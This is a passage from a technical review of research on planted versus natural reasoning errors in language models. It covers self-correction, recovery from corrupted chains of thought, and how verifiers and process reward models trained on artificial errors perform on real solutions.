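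Their evidence from the models' activations is harder to explain away. They averaged the difference in activations between answers that followed a corrupted draft and answers that followed a sound one. Adding this average difference to a model's activations while it checked solutions raised its accuracy on the flawed solutions in ProcessBench by about 5 points. Those solutions contain natural errors, so a difference computed from planted errors helped with natural ones too.

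Recovery was much rarer without a planted error. At most 1.9% of all attempts had a wrong conclusion in the draft but a right answer. This figure is low partly because most drafts were right. Among wrong drafts, the recovery rate was between 0% and 11%, depending on the model and the problems, still far below the R1 models' rate for planted errors.

However, the two rates aren't measured on comparable problems. The researchers planted an error in every problem, including easy ones, while a model's own drafts go wrong mostly on problems that are hard for it. The natural figures also exclude mistakes that the model fixed within a draft, because those drafts counted as right.

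*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* reports much better recovery. The researchers took 600 competition problems that all nine of their models could solve. They interrupted each model's correct reasoning at one of five points, added a wrong step written by another model and let the original model continue. Most models still reached the right answer nearly every time, although early interruptions lowered accuracy more and the smallest model recovered least well. The two strongest stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps with reasoning between them.

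The results were better partly because every model was already known to be able to solve every problem. Another reason may be that some of the "wrong" steps were correct. In one example from the paper, writing a 5 in front of a two-digit number produces a number that is 12 less than nine times the original. In the inserted step, the new number equals 500 plus the original, and also equals nine times the original minus 12. Both statements are true (the original number is 64, and 564 = 576 − 12), so there was no error to recover from. One example isn't enough to tell how common this was, but near-perfect recovery is less impressive if some of the planted errors weren't errors.

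Weaker models tend to carry errors forward. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) had 13 models complete solutions that had been damaged in various ways. Small models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy when the damage was a mathematical error and about 10% when it was a skipped step. The loss from mathematical errors was much smaller in larger models. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* describes even reasoning models as typically carrying an early error forward. A corrupter that lets the model continue freely after an error will therefore get mostly propagated errors from a weak model and many repaired ones from a strong model.

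### Mistakes that never reach the answer

Some natural mistakes go uncorrected, but the final answer is still right. The solver may never use the false line, or a second mistake may cancel the first. A solver can also guess a result that is true.

*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found flawed reasoning behind right answers about as often as experts had found it on the hardest problems in ProcessBench. The solutions came from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Graduate students with competition experience checked the reasoning, and each label went through three rounds of review by different people.

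| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning (high-school olympiads) | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| Total | 146 | 117 | 58 |

Of the 117 right answers, 59 came from flawed reasoning. The annotators failed a solution for even a single logical gap, and annotators more lenient about omissions would have passed more of them.

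The kind of mistake matters as much as the number of mistakes. Across the whole dataset, which also includes proofs, logical fallacies were the main fault in 59.8% of the flawed solutions and guessing in 34.1%. Calculation errors, mishandled inequalities and circular arguments together made up the remaining 6% or so. A slip in a necessary calculation usually makes the answer wrong, but a solver who tries a few cases and assumes the pattern holds will often get the right answer.

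Many methods for planting errors keep only those that change the final answer. This filter suited Yee and colleagues, who needed the answer to show whether the model had recovered from the error. But it harms data for verifiers, partly because it discards unjustified leaps to true conclusions. Also, if every correct solution ends in the right answer and every corrupted one in a wrong answer, a verifier that can solve the problem can tell them apart without reading the steps. It would need to read them only to locate the error in a solution with a wrong answer.

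General-purpose models struggle to identify flawed solutions that reach the right answer. Of the 26 flawed solutions to OpenMathReasoning problems, 22 had the right answer. OpenAI's o1 had an F1 (the usual measure, based on precision and recall) of only 20.0 at identifying the flawed solutions to these problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70.4. On the international olympiad problems, o1 scored 94.0 and Gemini 97.5, but nearly all the reasoning there was flawed, so a judge that rejected every solution would also have scored well.

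### Mistakes that the solver takes back

First-error labels are an awkward fit for reasoning models, which often change course. A solution to Ana's problem might run like this:

1. 12 / 3 = 4
2. 4 × 2 = 6
3. Wait, 4 × 2 = 8
4. 20 − 8 = 12

Suppose step 2 of a solution is false, but the model then corrects the mistake, so steps 3 and 4 and the final answer are correct. If labeling stops at step 2, the labels leave out the correction. A verifier trained on labels that mark every later step as wrong would learn to penalize such corrections.

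*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) instead counts a step as incorrect if it builds on an earlier mistake without fixing it, and as correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, sound approach. Under these rules, only step 2 in the example is wrong. The rules don't separate inherited errors from new ones, as premise links do, but they do mark where the reasoning becomes correct again.

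They also tested three existing PRMs on two sets of solutions with right answers. One set had no mistakes, and the other had mistakes that the solver later corrected. The figures are the share of solutions that each PRM judged correct.

| PRM | No mistakes | Corrected mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Yang and colleagues treat the drop as a failure. But a PRM that rejects a solution because step 2 is false has done what first-error labels train it to do, and it would get credit on a benchmark for finding the first wrong step. Whether the solution counts as flawed depends on the use. Someone choosing among answers would want to accept it, while someone studying where the solver makes mistakes would want step 2 marked.

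Researchers also disagree about whether a step counts as an error if it is later corrected or abandoned. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) prompts a model to read the later reasoning and mark a step as incorrect if that reasoning had to fix a flaw in it, even if the answer is right. In GPRM, an abandoned attempt is not supposed to count as the first error. Both use later text to judge an earlier step, but they could give opposite labels to the same false start.

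Rollout labels become even less reliable when the model that finishes the solutions can correct itself. Yang and colleagues labeled the same 1,000 solutions twice, using a different model for the completions each time. The two sets of labels agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as solutions got longer.

It is less clear how much a verifier gains from labels beyond the first error. When trained with labels only up to that error, the researchers' PRM chose a right answer from 64 attempts on 78.0% of MATH problems, compared with 79.2% when trained with all the labels on the same solutions. On the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, the figures were 20.0% and 23.3%, a difference of one problem.

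Altering one step of a tidy reference solution produces no false starts, so a verifier trained only on such data has no examples of a solver taking back a mistake. A corrupter could plant a wrong step together with its correction, but the verifier could then learn to flag whatever comes before "Wait" without checking any mathematics, and it would often be wrong. In the study of interrupted reasoning, about 15% of sentences in undisturbed text expressed doubt. That share jumped right after an interruption and returned to normal within about five sentences. In one case, a model wrote "Wait" after a correct step that another model had supplied, checked the step, and agreed with it.

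## Models that learn to correct planted errors but not their own

Training a model on solutions that contain a wrong step, an acknowledgement of the error and a correction might teach it to catch its own mistakes. Wu and colleagues tested this with planted errors that closely resembled the ones their models made. The models learned to correct the planted errors but did much worse at correcting natural ones. Making planted errors resemble a model's own may therefore not be enough to teach it to correct its mistakes.

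The idea of training on planted errors came from self-driving cars. A model trained only on good driving drifted on the road until it straddled the lane boundary, because it had little experience of getting back to the middle. Its developers fixed this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the model to steer back. Wu and colleagues hoped that planted errors would similarly teach language models to recover from mistakes in their reasoning.

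### The training data

They used small versions of Qwen2.5-Math, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and two tasks: multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. For each model and task, they trained one copy on correct solutions only. They trained a second copy on a mixture in which 20% of the solutions contained between one and four planted errors at random places. After each error came an admission and the correct step. In Ana's solution, step 2 would become:

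1. 4 × 2 = 6
2. Ah! I made a mistake
3. 4 × 2 = 8

Training normally teaches a model to predict every line it reads, including wrong ones, so the researchers masked the loss on the wrong line. The model could still read that line but was trained only to write the admission and the correction.

They based the planted errors on mistakes they had seen models make after training on correct solutions. In one example, an extra carry changes the answer to 9872 + 86380 from 96252 to 106252. They then adjusted how often each type of multiplication error appeared, using a fourth model to find the mix that gave the highest accuracy.

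In the Sudoku solutions, every correct move fills a cell where only one number fits. Half of the planted errors were invalid moves, such as repeating a number in a row. The other half were unjustified moves, which filled a cell where more than one number still fitted. The number chosen in an unjustified move may turn out to be right.

### Nearly all the wrong lines matched

To check how realistic the multiplication errors were, Wu and colleagues collected 100 flawed solutions from each model trained on correct solutions. They cut each solution just before its first error and had the corrupter write 10,000 wrong versions of the next line. At least one version exactly matched the model's own wrong line in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 96.0% for Llama and 99.0% for Gemma.

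For 70% of Qwen's errors and 30% of Gemma's, the corrupter had more than a 15% chance of writing exactly the same wrong line, and a set of rules could hardly be expected to match much more closely. These matches were therefore not just a result of giving the corrupter 10,000 tries, which could be enough to match a line it almost never writes.

The researchers then tested whether the second copy of each model could recover from an error by giving it a solution that stopped right after the first wrong line and letting it continue. They counted the error as recognized if the next line admitted a mistake, and as corrected if the line after that was also right. The errors were either planted or made by the copy trained on correct solutions.

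| Model and task | Measure | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | Recognition | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | Recognition | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Recognition | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Correction | 99% | 40% |

Recognition fell drastically from planted to natural errors in every combination of model and task except Qwen on multiplication. Giving the admission and correction more weight in Qwen's multiplication training made little difference. Making the output more random helped Gemma and Llama a little, but they still did more than 40 percentage points worse on natural errors than on planted ones.

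Training on planted errors raised every model's final accuracy in multiplication by less than 5 points. In Sudoku, Qwen and Llama gained about 10 points and Gemma gained nothing.

Even Qwen's gain in Sudoku probably didn't come mainly from correcting mistakes. If Qwen noticed only 8% of the errors made by the copy trained on correct solutions, correcting those errors could have raised accuracy by at most 8 points, even if that copy had failed every puzzle. Qwen may have corrected some mistakes later in the solution, which the test didn't count, or it may have learned to make fewer mistakes, so better final accuracy doesn't show that a model has learned to correct itself.

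### Where the errors occur

Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to context: a model makes its own errors in particular places, where the wrong line seems likely to it. Their coverage test compared the corrupter's wrong lines with the model's at the same point in a solution. It didn't compare how often each of them goes wrong at that point. Let c be the problem and the steps so far, and let e be a wrong line. The two kinds of error then have these frequencies:

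planted: u(c) × C(e | c)

natural: w(c) × M(e | c, the line is wrong)

Here u(c) is how often the corrupter chooses that point, and w(c) is how often the model makes an error there. Even if C and M match perfectly, u and w can be very different.

Suppose the training solutions contain 100 equally common kinds of addition, and a model gets 99 kinds right but always makes the same mistake on the remaining kind. If the corrupter chooses additions at random, only 1% of planted errors will be in the kind the model gets wrong. The model can catch the other 99% by redoing each sum and objecting if it gets a different answer. But this method would catch none of the model's own errors, because redoing the sum would give the same wrong answer.

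The models' failed corrections partly fit this explanation. Wu and colleagues report that a model that admitted a mistake but didn't fix it almost always wrote the same wrong line again. But they give only one figure for this, which is that Qwen, in multiplication, repeated the original error in 25% of the cases where it failed to correct a natural one. Qwen had admitted a mistake in nearly two-thirds of those failures (38 of every 60), so "almost always" seems too strong for that model.

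Redoing the calculation alone can't explain why Qwen flagged so many errors that it then failed to correct. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that a model may have separate mechanisms for calculating a step and checking it, without having learned to use the result of the check to change the calculation.

Another possible explanation is that checking a multiplication step may be about as hard as doing it, so a model that gets a step wrong may not be able to check it either. Sudoku was added to test this, because checking a Sudoku move is much easier than finding one. Two models gained more in Sudoku than in multiplication, but recognition of natural errors still collapsed, so easy checking was evidently not enough to prevent the collapse.

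### Is a likely error harder to notice?

If context is the explanation, a model should find it harder to detect an error to which it assigns a high probability. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) provides mixed evidence from trivia questions. Gemma 3 27B accepted 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. It detected wrong answers more easily when the researchers substituted them for its own. Its sensitivity, on a scale where 0 means that it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, was 1.67 for its own answers, 2.57 for plausible substitutes and 5.08 for unrelated ones.

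Among Gemma's own wrong answers, however, the probability it had assigned to an answer did not predict whether it would detect the error. The AUROC was 0.481, about the same as chance, compared with 0.737 for its stated confidence. Plausibility helps explain why Gemma's own errors are harder for it to detect than unrelated ones, but not which of its own errors it will miss. All of these answers were the model's first choice, so their probabilities may have varied too little to reveal an effect.

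A model's own errors could also be harder for it to catch because they are harder for any model to catch. In the tests by Pandit and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions, but all three verifiers also had more trouble with errors from the stronger models than with those from the weakest. *Verification Mirage* (2026) separates bias towards a model's own answers from the difficulty of the errors, using questions about medical images. Six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers in a fresh context, without being told which model had written them. Models were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing its errors were. So a model can be biased towards its own answer even when it can't see its earlier reasoning and isn't told that the answer is its own.

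A wrong line can also mislead a model that didn't write it. Srivatsa and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Math-72B to correct students' solutions and found that it often repeated the first mistake. In one example, it copied the wrong step even though it got that step right when solving the problem from scratch.

### The same error in someone else's message

Models may also fail to correct an error because it appears in their own reply. To test this, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's answer. Tsui calls the gap a "blind spot" and measures it as

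1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% of the time after the same error in its own answer, its blind spot is 75%, the relative drop in accuracy. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models that were not trained to reason at length. These models often had the knowledge to correct their errors but didn't use it, since they corrected the same errors when they came from a user.

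Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 solutions that included corrections reduced it by 76.0%, although more than 98% of those solutions were not mathematical. The training result is much more encouraging than the results from Wu and colleagues and suggests a model can learn the habit of correcting errors from unrelated material.

However, the models had not made the errors in Tsui's main tests themselves, so those tests provide little evidence about whether models can correct their own. Tsui also collected mistakes that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made in ProcessBench and presented them as the user's. The models reached the right answer in only 6% to 10% of cases. The location of an error therefore explains much of the difficulty with planted errors but only a small part of the difficulty with natural ones.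 In most of the cases they got wrong, the models may not have known how to solve the problem.

Pointing out the mistake doesn't help much either. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a detector flagged suspicious steps in a model's solutions to grade-school problems, and the model was prompted to redo them. It corrected at most 11.8% of its errors.

### Natural errors can go out of date

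In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had already found a problem with the obvious remedy, which is to train on the model's own errors. They collected wrong attempts at MATH problems from Gemini 1.5 Flash, paired them with correct ones, and trained the same model to turn the wrong attempts into correct ones. The errors were natural and, at the start of training, on-policy.

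Before training, asking the model to revise its answers lowered its accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. After training, revision raised it from 52.4% to 54.2%. Most of the improvement came from spoiling fewer correct answers. The share of problems on which the model replaced a right answer with a wrong one fell from 15.8% to 3.6%, while the share on which it fixed a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.4%.

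As training went on, the model got better at correcting the original attempts but worse at correcting its new ones. Training had changed the mistakes it made, so the collected errors no longer matched its own. Kumar and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps producing new attempts and is rewarded for improving them. Before this training, revision lowered the model's accuracy on MATH by 11.2 points. Afterward, revision raised it by 4.4 points, an improvement of 15.6 points.

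The mismatch that Wu and colleagues describe is therefore not unique to planted errors. Old natural errors can cause it too.

Training on a model's own current mistakes may not be enough either. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on checked corrections of their own mistakes. The models got better at predicting the corrections in held-out problems. But when they continued from a mistake without help, they recovered less often than models given the researchers' standard training. This was a small pilot with 25 and 20 held-out questions, and the models already solved 86% to 92% of those before training.

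### Limits of the experiment

Wu and colleagues did not train any model on its own errors in the same format, although they could check every step in both tasks automatically. Their results therefore show that practice on planted errors transfers poorly, but not that practice on natural errors would have worked better. Wu and colleagues suggest that the results help explain the success of reinforcement learning, but they report no reinforcement learning runs on these tasks.

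The coverage test included only multiplication. The largest drop, from 94% to 8%, was in Sudoku, where nobody measured how well the planted errors matched the natural ones. If most natural errors were unjustified moves and most of the errors Qwen recognized were invalid moves, a difference in error types could explain much of the drop.

The "on-policy" errors came from the copy of each model trained on correct solutions, not from the copy being tested, so they were not strictly on-policy. They probably also occurred at harder steps than the planted errors. The corrupter chose steps at random, but Qwen solved 92% of multiplication problems after training on correct solutions, so its remaining errors would tend to be in the hardest calculations. A fairer test would plant errors at the steps where the model had gone wrong, using wrong lines it had not written. If the model corrected those much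 more often than its own errors, the difference would have to come from the wrong line and not from the difficulty of the step.

The models were also small and the tasks artificial. Newer models can do much better, at least when they reason at length. Qiu and Agarwal tested Qwen3 models of three sizes with thinking mode on, giving each 50 of its own partial solutions that ended in a mistake. The models recovered 48.5% to 66% of the time without seeing a correct solution, and 74.5% to 88.5% of the time when shown one. In a separate test, however, they correctly flagged only 13% to 25.5% of flawed partial solutions. As with the silent recoveries described earlier, they may have recovered simply by solving the problem again.

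Correcting one's own work is a different task from verifying someone else's, because a verifier usually hasn't written the line it is judging and doesn't have to produce the right one. The failure Wu and colleagues found is therefore a reason for caution about training verifiers on planted errors, but it doesn't show that such training fails.

### An experiment in which inserted errors helped

A year earlier, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had found large benefits from similar data. They trained models from scratch on artificial word problems in which many quantities depend on one another. All calculations used small whole numbers, so the hard part was working out the quantities in the right order.

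In every inserted mistake, the solution began to define a quantity before calculating everything that quantity depended on. In Ana's problem, this would be like starting to work out the change before knowing the bill. A marker meaning "go back" followed each mistake, and the correct step came next.

The researchers tested the models on problems that needed 23 operations, although the training problems needed at most 15. In the table, the error rate is the chance of inserting a mistake before each step.

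| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| From scratch on correct solutions | 77.7% |
| From scratch, 20% error rate | 91.6% |
| From scratch, 50% error rate | 93.6% |
| Correct solutions first, then light fine-tuning at a 20% error rate | 63% to 79% |
| Correct solutions first, then full training at a 20% error rate | 88.3% |

The models trained from scratch all saw the same amount of text, so those trained on text with mistakes saw fewer problems, yet they still did better. Masking the mistakes wasn't necessary. At a 20% error rate, the models went back to correct themselves fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, so they had not learned to make mistakes just to correct them.

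Light fine-tuning here means LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small number of added parameters. Ye and colleagues conclude that learning to correct errors requires bigger changes to the model than LoRA can make. The amount of training may therefore partly explain the different results. Wu and colleagues trained finished models for 10,000 updates, while the successful models had learned from mistakes throughout their training or in a second phase as long as the first.

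The type of mistake probably also mattered. A model trained on these artificial problems mostly goes wrong by starting on a quantity too early, which is what the inserted mistakes imitated. The marker also came early in the mistake, after the quantity's name and before any calculation, so the model could look back through the solution and see that a value was missing. To detect a wrong carry, however, the model has to redo the addition.

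Even in this setting, the model's own mistakes were harder to detect. Ye and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether a quantity was ready to be calculated. The classifier was right 99% of the time overall, but only about 60% of the time when the model had just made a mistake. When they used it to make the model go back and try again, the model's accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%.

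The two studies also measured different things. Ye and colleagues measured final accuracy and did not test whether their models recovered better from inserted mistakes than from their own. Some of the gain in accuracy may have come from learning which quantities depend on which, because every inserted mistake is also an example of a quantity that can't be computed yet.

A further experiment fits that interpretation. The researchers created fake mistakes by naming a quantity from later in the solution, whether or not the model could already calculate it, so some of the fakes were valid steps. The fakes raised accuracy to 91.0% at a 20% rate, almost as much as real mistakes did, but lowered it to 61.1% at a 50% rate. A moderate number of fakes could still teach a model not to skip steps, even if they were poor examples of errors.

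### Reinforcement learning from flawed openings

In reinforcement learning, a researcher can plant the first mistake in a solution, have the model write the rest, and base the reward on whether the answer is right. Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, tried this with Qwen3-4B and 500 competition problems. GPT-4o-mini wrote the flawed openings. One gave the interior angle of a regular polygon with n sides as 180n/(n − 2) degrees instead of 180(n − 2)/n.

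| Training | Normal problems | Problems with a flawed opening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 20% |
| Without flawed openings | 41% | 19% |
| With calculation errors | 37% | 21% |
| With reasoning errors | 38% | 23% |
| With both | 41% | 24% |

Training with both kinds of error did not reduce accuracy on normal problems and may have helped with flawed openings. But each test used only 100 problems, so the standard error of each score is 4 or 5 points. The 5-point lead over ordinary reinforcement learning could easily be due to chance, as Amjith and colleagues acknowledge.

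GPT-4o-mini also wrote the flawed openings in the test, so the results don't show whether the model got better at recovering from its own mistakes. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It starts reinforcement learning from parts of the model's own failed attempts and reports that this improves recovery from misleading early steps. Neither study compares planted and natural openings under the same training.

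### Reinforcement learning after corrupted training

Errors can also get into training data without corrections, for example when a language model writes the solutions and nobody checks them. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning can undo the damage from training on such errors. They first sorted 601 wrong solutions by OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, and found that six types of error covered 93.5% of them. A program then planted errors of these types in grade-school solutions and recalculated the later steps. The researchers varied the type and place of the error, the share of corrupted solutions, and whether the reasoning, the final answer or both were wrong. This gave 361 versions of the training data, including one uncorrupted set for comparison.

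A problem counted as solved if at least one of two attempts was right. After training on uncorrupted solutions, the model solved 43.6% of problems. When every solution was corrupted, the average fell to 13.8%. Reinforcement learning on the original problems, with rewards for correct answers, then raised accuracy to about 60% in both cases. The worst of the corrupted versions ended only 1.83 percentage points below the uncorrupted one.

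The model didn't need solutions to similar problems. After training on eight short examples of false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, and then reinforcement learning, it solved 69.3% of problems, compared with 60.7% when it started from thousands of correct solutions and 35.0% when it started with no examples. Misra and colleagues conclude that the early examples taught the model how to lay out an answer and the rewards taught it how to reason. The scoring rules support part of this explanation, because an answer counted only if it was in the exact format required, and the model that started without examples often produced poorly formatted solutions.

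These results come from one small model and easy problems. They show that reinforcement learning can remove the effects of planted errors, which is different from using planted errors to teach correction. None of the corrupted solutions contained an acknowledgment or correction of a mistake.

The rescue also depended on rewards from a reliable answer key. A verifier trained with reinforcement learning would need equally reliable step labels.

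## How verifiers trained on planted errors do on real solutions

Several studies have trained verifiers on planted or other artificial errors and tested them on solutions that language models wrote while trying to solve the problems correctly. Most found some improvement over an untrained model or a simple vote. Few tested whether the same amount of training on natural errors improves verifiers more, which anyone choosing between the two kinds of errors needs to know.

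### FG-PRM

Li, Luo and Du built FG-PRM in 2024 from six verifiers, each trained to detect one type of error. The examples below illustrate these types using Ana's problem. The last column gives FG-PRM's F1 (here the usual kind, based on precision and recall) on planted errors in MATH problems.

| Type | What is wrong with the step | Example | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context inconsistency | It contradicts the problem | "Ana buys 15 pens" | 0.488 |
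| Logical inconsistency | It contradicts an earlier step | "There are 5 groups, so 5 × 2 = 10" | 0.549 |
| Instruction inconsistency | It doesn't do what the problem asks | Giving the bill instead of the change | 0.529 |
| Calculation error | The calculation is false | 4 × 2 = 6 | 0.398 |
| Factual inconsistency | It contradicts a known fact | "A dollar is 90 cents" | 0.422 |
| Fabrication | It relies on something nobody can verify | Citing an invented theorem about prices | 0.608 |

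Llama-3-70B planted these errors by choosing and rewriting steps in correct solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. Calculation errors went only into steps that contained a calculation or formula, context inconsistencies only into steps that used information from the problem, and logical inconsistencies only into steps that used an earlier result. This produced 12,000 examples from each dataset, with equal numbers of each error type.

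Some of the instructions have little to do with mathematics. Those for fabrications suggest inventing an 1875 treaty on international post, or a survey about dreams by an imaginary institute. Such inventions are easy to notice, and solvers seldom write them. GPT-3.5, without training for the task, found 92% of the planted fabrications. Its average F1 over the six types was 0.513, slightly above FG-PRM's 0.499, but only because it did so well on fabrications.

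To test FG-PRM on natural errors, the team had GPT-3.5 solve MATH problems and five experts label the steps by error type. FG-PRM's average F1 was 0.484, close to its 0.499 on planted errors. From planted to natural errors, its F1 fell from 0.608 to 0.484 for fabrications and rose from 0.488 to 0.526 for context inconsistencies. The average across the other four types hardly changed.

This is weaker evidence of good transfer than it looks, because the experts assembled the natural set to contain 50 solutions for each error type, each with at least one error of that type. The set therefore doesn't reflect how often GPT-3.5 makes each mistake, and this kind of F1 depends heavily on that frequency, even when the verifier is equally good. Suppose a verifier catches 60% of calculation errors and wrongly flags 5% of other steps. If 100 of 1,000 steps contain a calculation error, it flags 60 of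 them and 45 others, for an F1 of 0.59. If only 10 steps do, it flags 6 of them and about 50 others, and its F1 falls to 0.18.

One of the scores for planted errors also looks wrong. For calculation errors, the paper reports a precision of 0.413, a recall of 0.546 and an F1 of 0.398, but F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it can't be lower than both. Those figures give an F1 of 0.470, which would raise the average for planted errors to 0.511 and nearly double the gap between planted and natural errors.

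A verifier trained on planted errors might do equally well on both tests while one trained on natural errors would have done better on both, so even a reliable gap of zero would not show that planted errors are as good for training as natural ones. Li, Luo and Du trained a verifier on solutions with human step labels, and it scored only 0.394 on natural context inconsistencies. But it was trained on 700 MATH solutions instead of 12,000, and its labels only marked steps as right or wrong, so it could not learn which type of error it was looking for.

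An example in the paper shows how FG-PRM can miss a natural mistake. The solver has to find the surface area of a box with edges of 5, 7 and 11. Step 6 gives 2 × 5 × 7 as 74 instead of 70, which makes the total 338. FG-PRM scored this step 0.87, meaning it was probably fine. It then flagged step 7, where the solver put 11 in place of 5. The researchers present this as a success because a PRM without error types missed step 7 as well. But neither verifier found the miscalculation in step 6, which was the first error. The solution still ended with the right answer, 334.

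### Choosing among 64 solutions

The team also had FG-PRM choose among 64 solutions that Llama-3-70B wrote for each problem. Each of FG-PRM's six verifiers estimates the probability that a step is free of one type of error, and a solution's score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities across all steps and verifiers. The table gives the percentage of problems for which each method chose a right answer. The researchers built every verifier twice, once on Longformer, an older model for long texts, and once on Llama-3-8B.

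| Method | GSM8K (Longformer / Llama) | MATH (Longformer / Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 88 | 48 |
| One PRM, human labels | 89 / 90 | 53 / 53 |
| One PRM, Math-Shepherd's rollout labels | 91 / 91 | 54 / 53 |
| One PRM, planted errors | 89 / 90 | 54 / 54 |
| Six PRMs, planted errors (FG-PRM) | 94 / 93 | 57 / 58 |

FG-PRM did best in every column, but planting doesn't seem to explain its lead. When the researchers trained a single PRM on the same planted errors without the type labels, it did about as well as a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's natural solutions. Both used the same base models and, by the researchers' count, 12,000 training examples, so this is one of the few comparisons of planted and natural errors with equal amounts of data. Math-Shepherd's labels are unreliable, however, so natural errors with better labels might have done better than planted ones. The planted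 errors also did no better than human-labeled solutions, even though there were about 17 times as many planted errors.

FG-PRM's advantage must then come from its error types or from combining six models. Each of the six helped. Removing the one for calculation errors lowered the score by 4 to 5 points, the most of any, and even removing the one for fabrications lowered it by 2. Combining several models often helps regardless of what they have learned, and the team didn't test six PRMs trained without types. A single model trained to recognize all six types reached only 90% on GSM8K and 54% on MATH.

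Errors don't have to be planted to be labeled by type. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* adds labels for mathematical and consistency errors to about 400,000 samples from PRM800K and another collection of model-written solutions. The resulting verifier scored 67.7 on PRMBench, compared with 65.5 for the previous best, and used a third as much training data.

### Errors planted in symbolic logic

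Li, Luo and Du had to trust that the steps Llama-3-70B wrote as errors were actually wrong. Chi and Wang avoid this by planting errors in chains of formal logic, where a program can check each altered step and recompute the steps after it. Finally, they turn the correct and flawed chains into matching stories in ordinary English.

This check doesn't apply to every type of error. About a fifth of the 20,000 training examples contain structural errors, in which the conclusion may be true but the step is out of order, applies a rule backwards, argues in a circle or repeats something already established. In the correct story, the solver first works out that Monkey Buns makes pastries shaped like animals and then uses this to conclude that he enjoys baking. In the version with the planted error, the solver skips the first step and reaches the same true conclusion without justifying it, so the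 story ends the same way.

The mix of errors is otherwise a poor match for mathematics. More than half of the examples (54%) confuse logical connectives, for instance by treating "A or B, but not both" as "A or B, or both". None contains a miscalculation. In another 5.9%, a repeated valid step is labelled as an error, much as in ROSCOE.

Chi and Wang trained Llama-3.1-8B on this data and tested it on ProcessBench, whose natural errors are all in mathematics. The scores are ProcessBench's F1, which differs from the F1 used for FG-PRM.

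| Training examples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 5,000 | 18.0 | 10.3 | 4.1 | 7.9 | 10.0 |
| 20,000 | 21.2 | 21.3 | 18.6 | 16.0 | 19.2 |

The rise from 4.1 to 19.2 shows that some of what the model learned from artificial logic carries over to natural mistakes in mathematics, though it may not be much. An F1 of 4.1 means that the untrained model either located very few errors or accepted very few correct solutions, so training could raise the score considerably just by moving the model away from that extreme. A verifier that accepted every correct solution would need to locate only 10.6% of the errors to score 19.2. The final score is also nearly the same on grade-school and olympiad problems, whereas verifiers that check the mathematics usually do far better on grade-school problems.

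The researchers didn't compare their PRM on ProcessBench with a verifier trained on 20,000 natural errors. They did compare it with PRMs trained on other process data in a different test, in which verifiers chose among eight answers to logic problems. Their PRM scored higher on average, 0.591 to 0.575 with Llama and 0.615 to 0.610 with Qwen, but it was being tested in its own subject, while the other PRMs were adapted to other material. With Llama, it isn't clear that their PRM beat a majority vote. The paper gives the vote an average of 0.574, but the seven scores listed for it average 0.609. One of those scores is higher than any method could have achieved on the same answers, so there must be a mistake in the table.

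### Random moves in planning problems

Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, take their steps from puzzles in which a solver has to find a sequence of moves to a goal. Suppose a car has to get from dock A to dock B, and an empty ferry is waiting at A. At each point, a program draws several random moves, and planning software grades them:

| Grade | Kind of move | Example |
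|---|---|---|
| 1 | Part of a best plan | Load the car |
| 0.75 | Valid but inefficient | Take a detour |
| 0.5 | Has to be undone | Sail to B without the car |
| 0.25 | Makes the goal unreachable | Leave a room through a door that breaks, with work left to do inside |
| 0 | Impossible | Unload a car that isn't on board |

The program then makes the best move and repeats the process from there, so no solution continues from a bad move. Templates turn the moves into English. The 11 kinds of puzzle produced about 985,000 graded steps.

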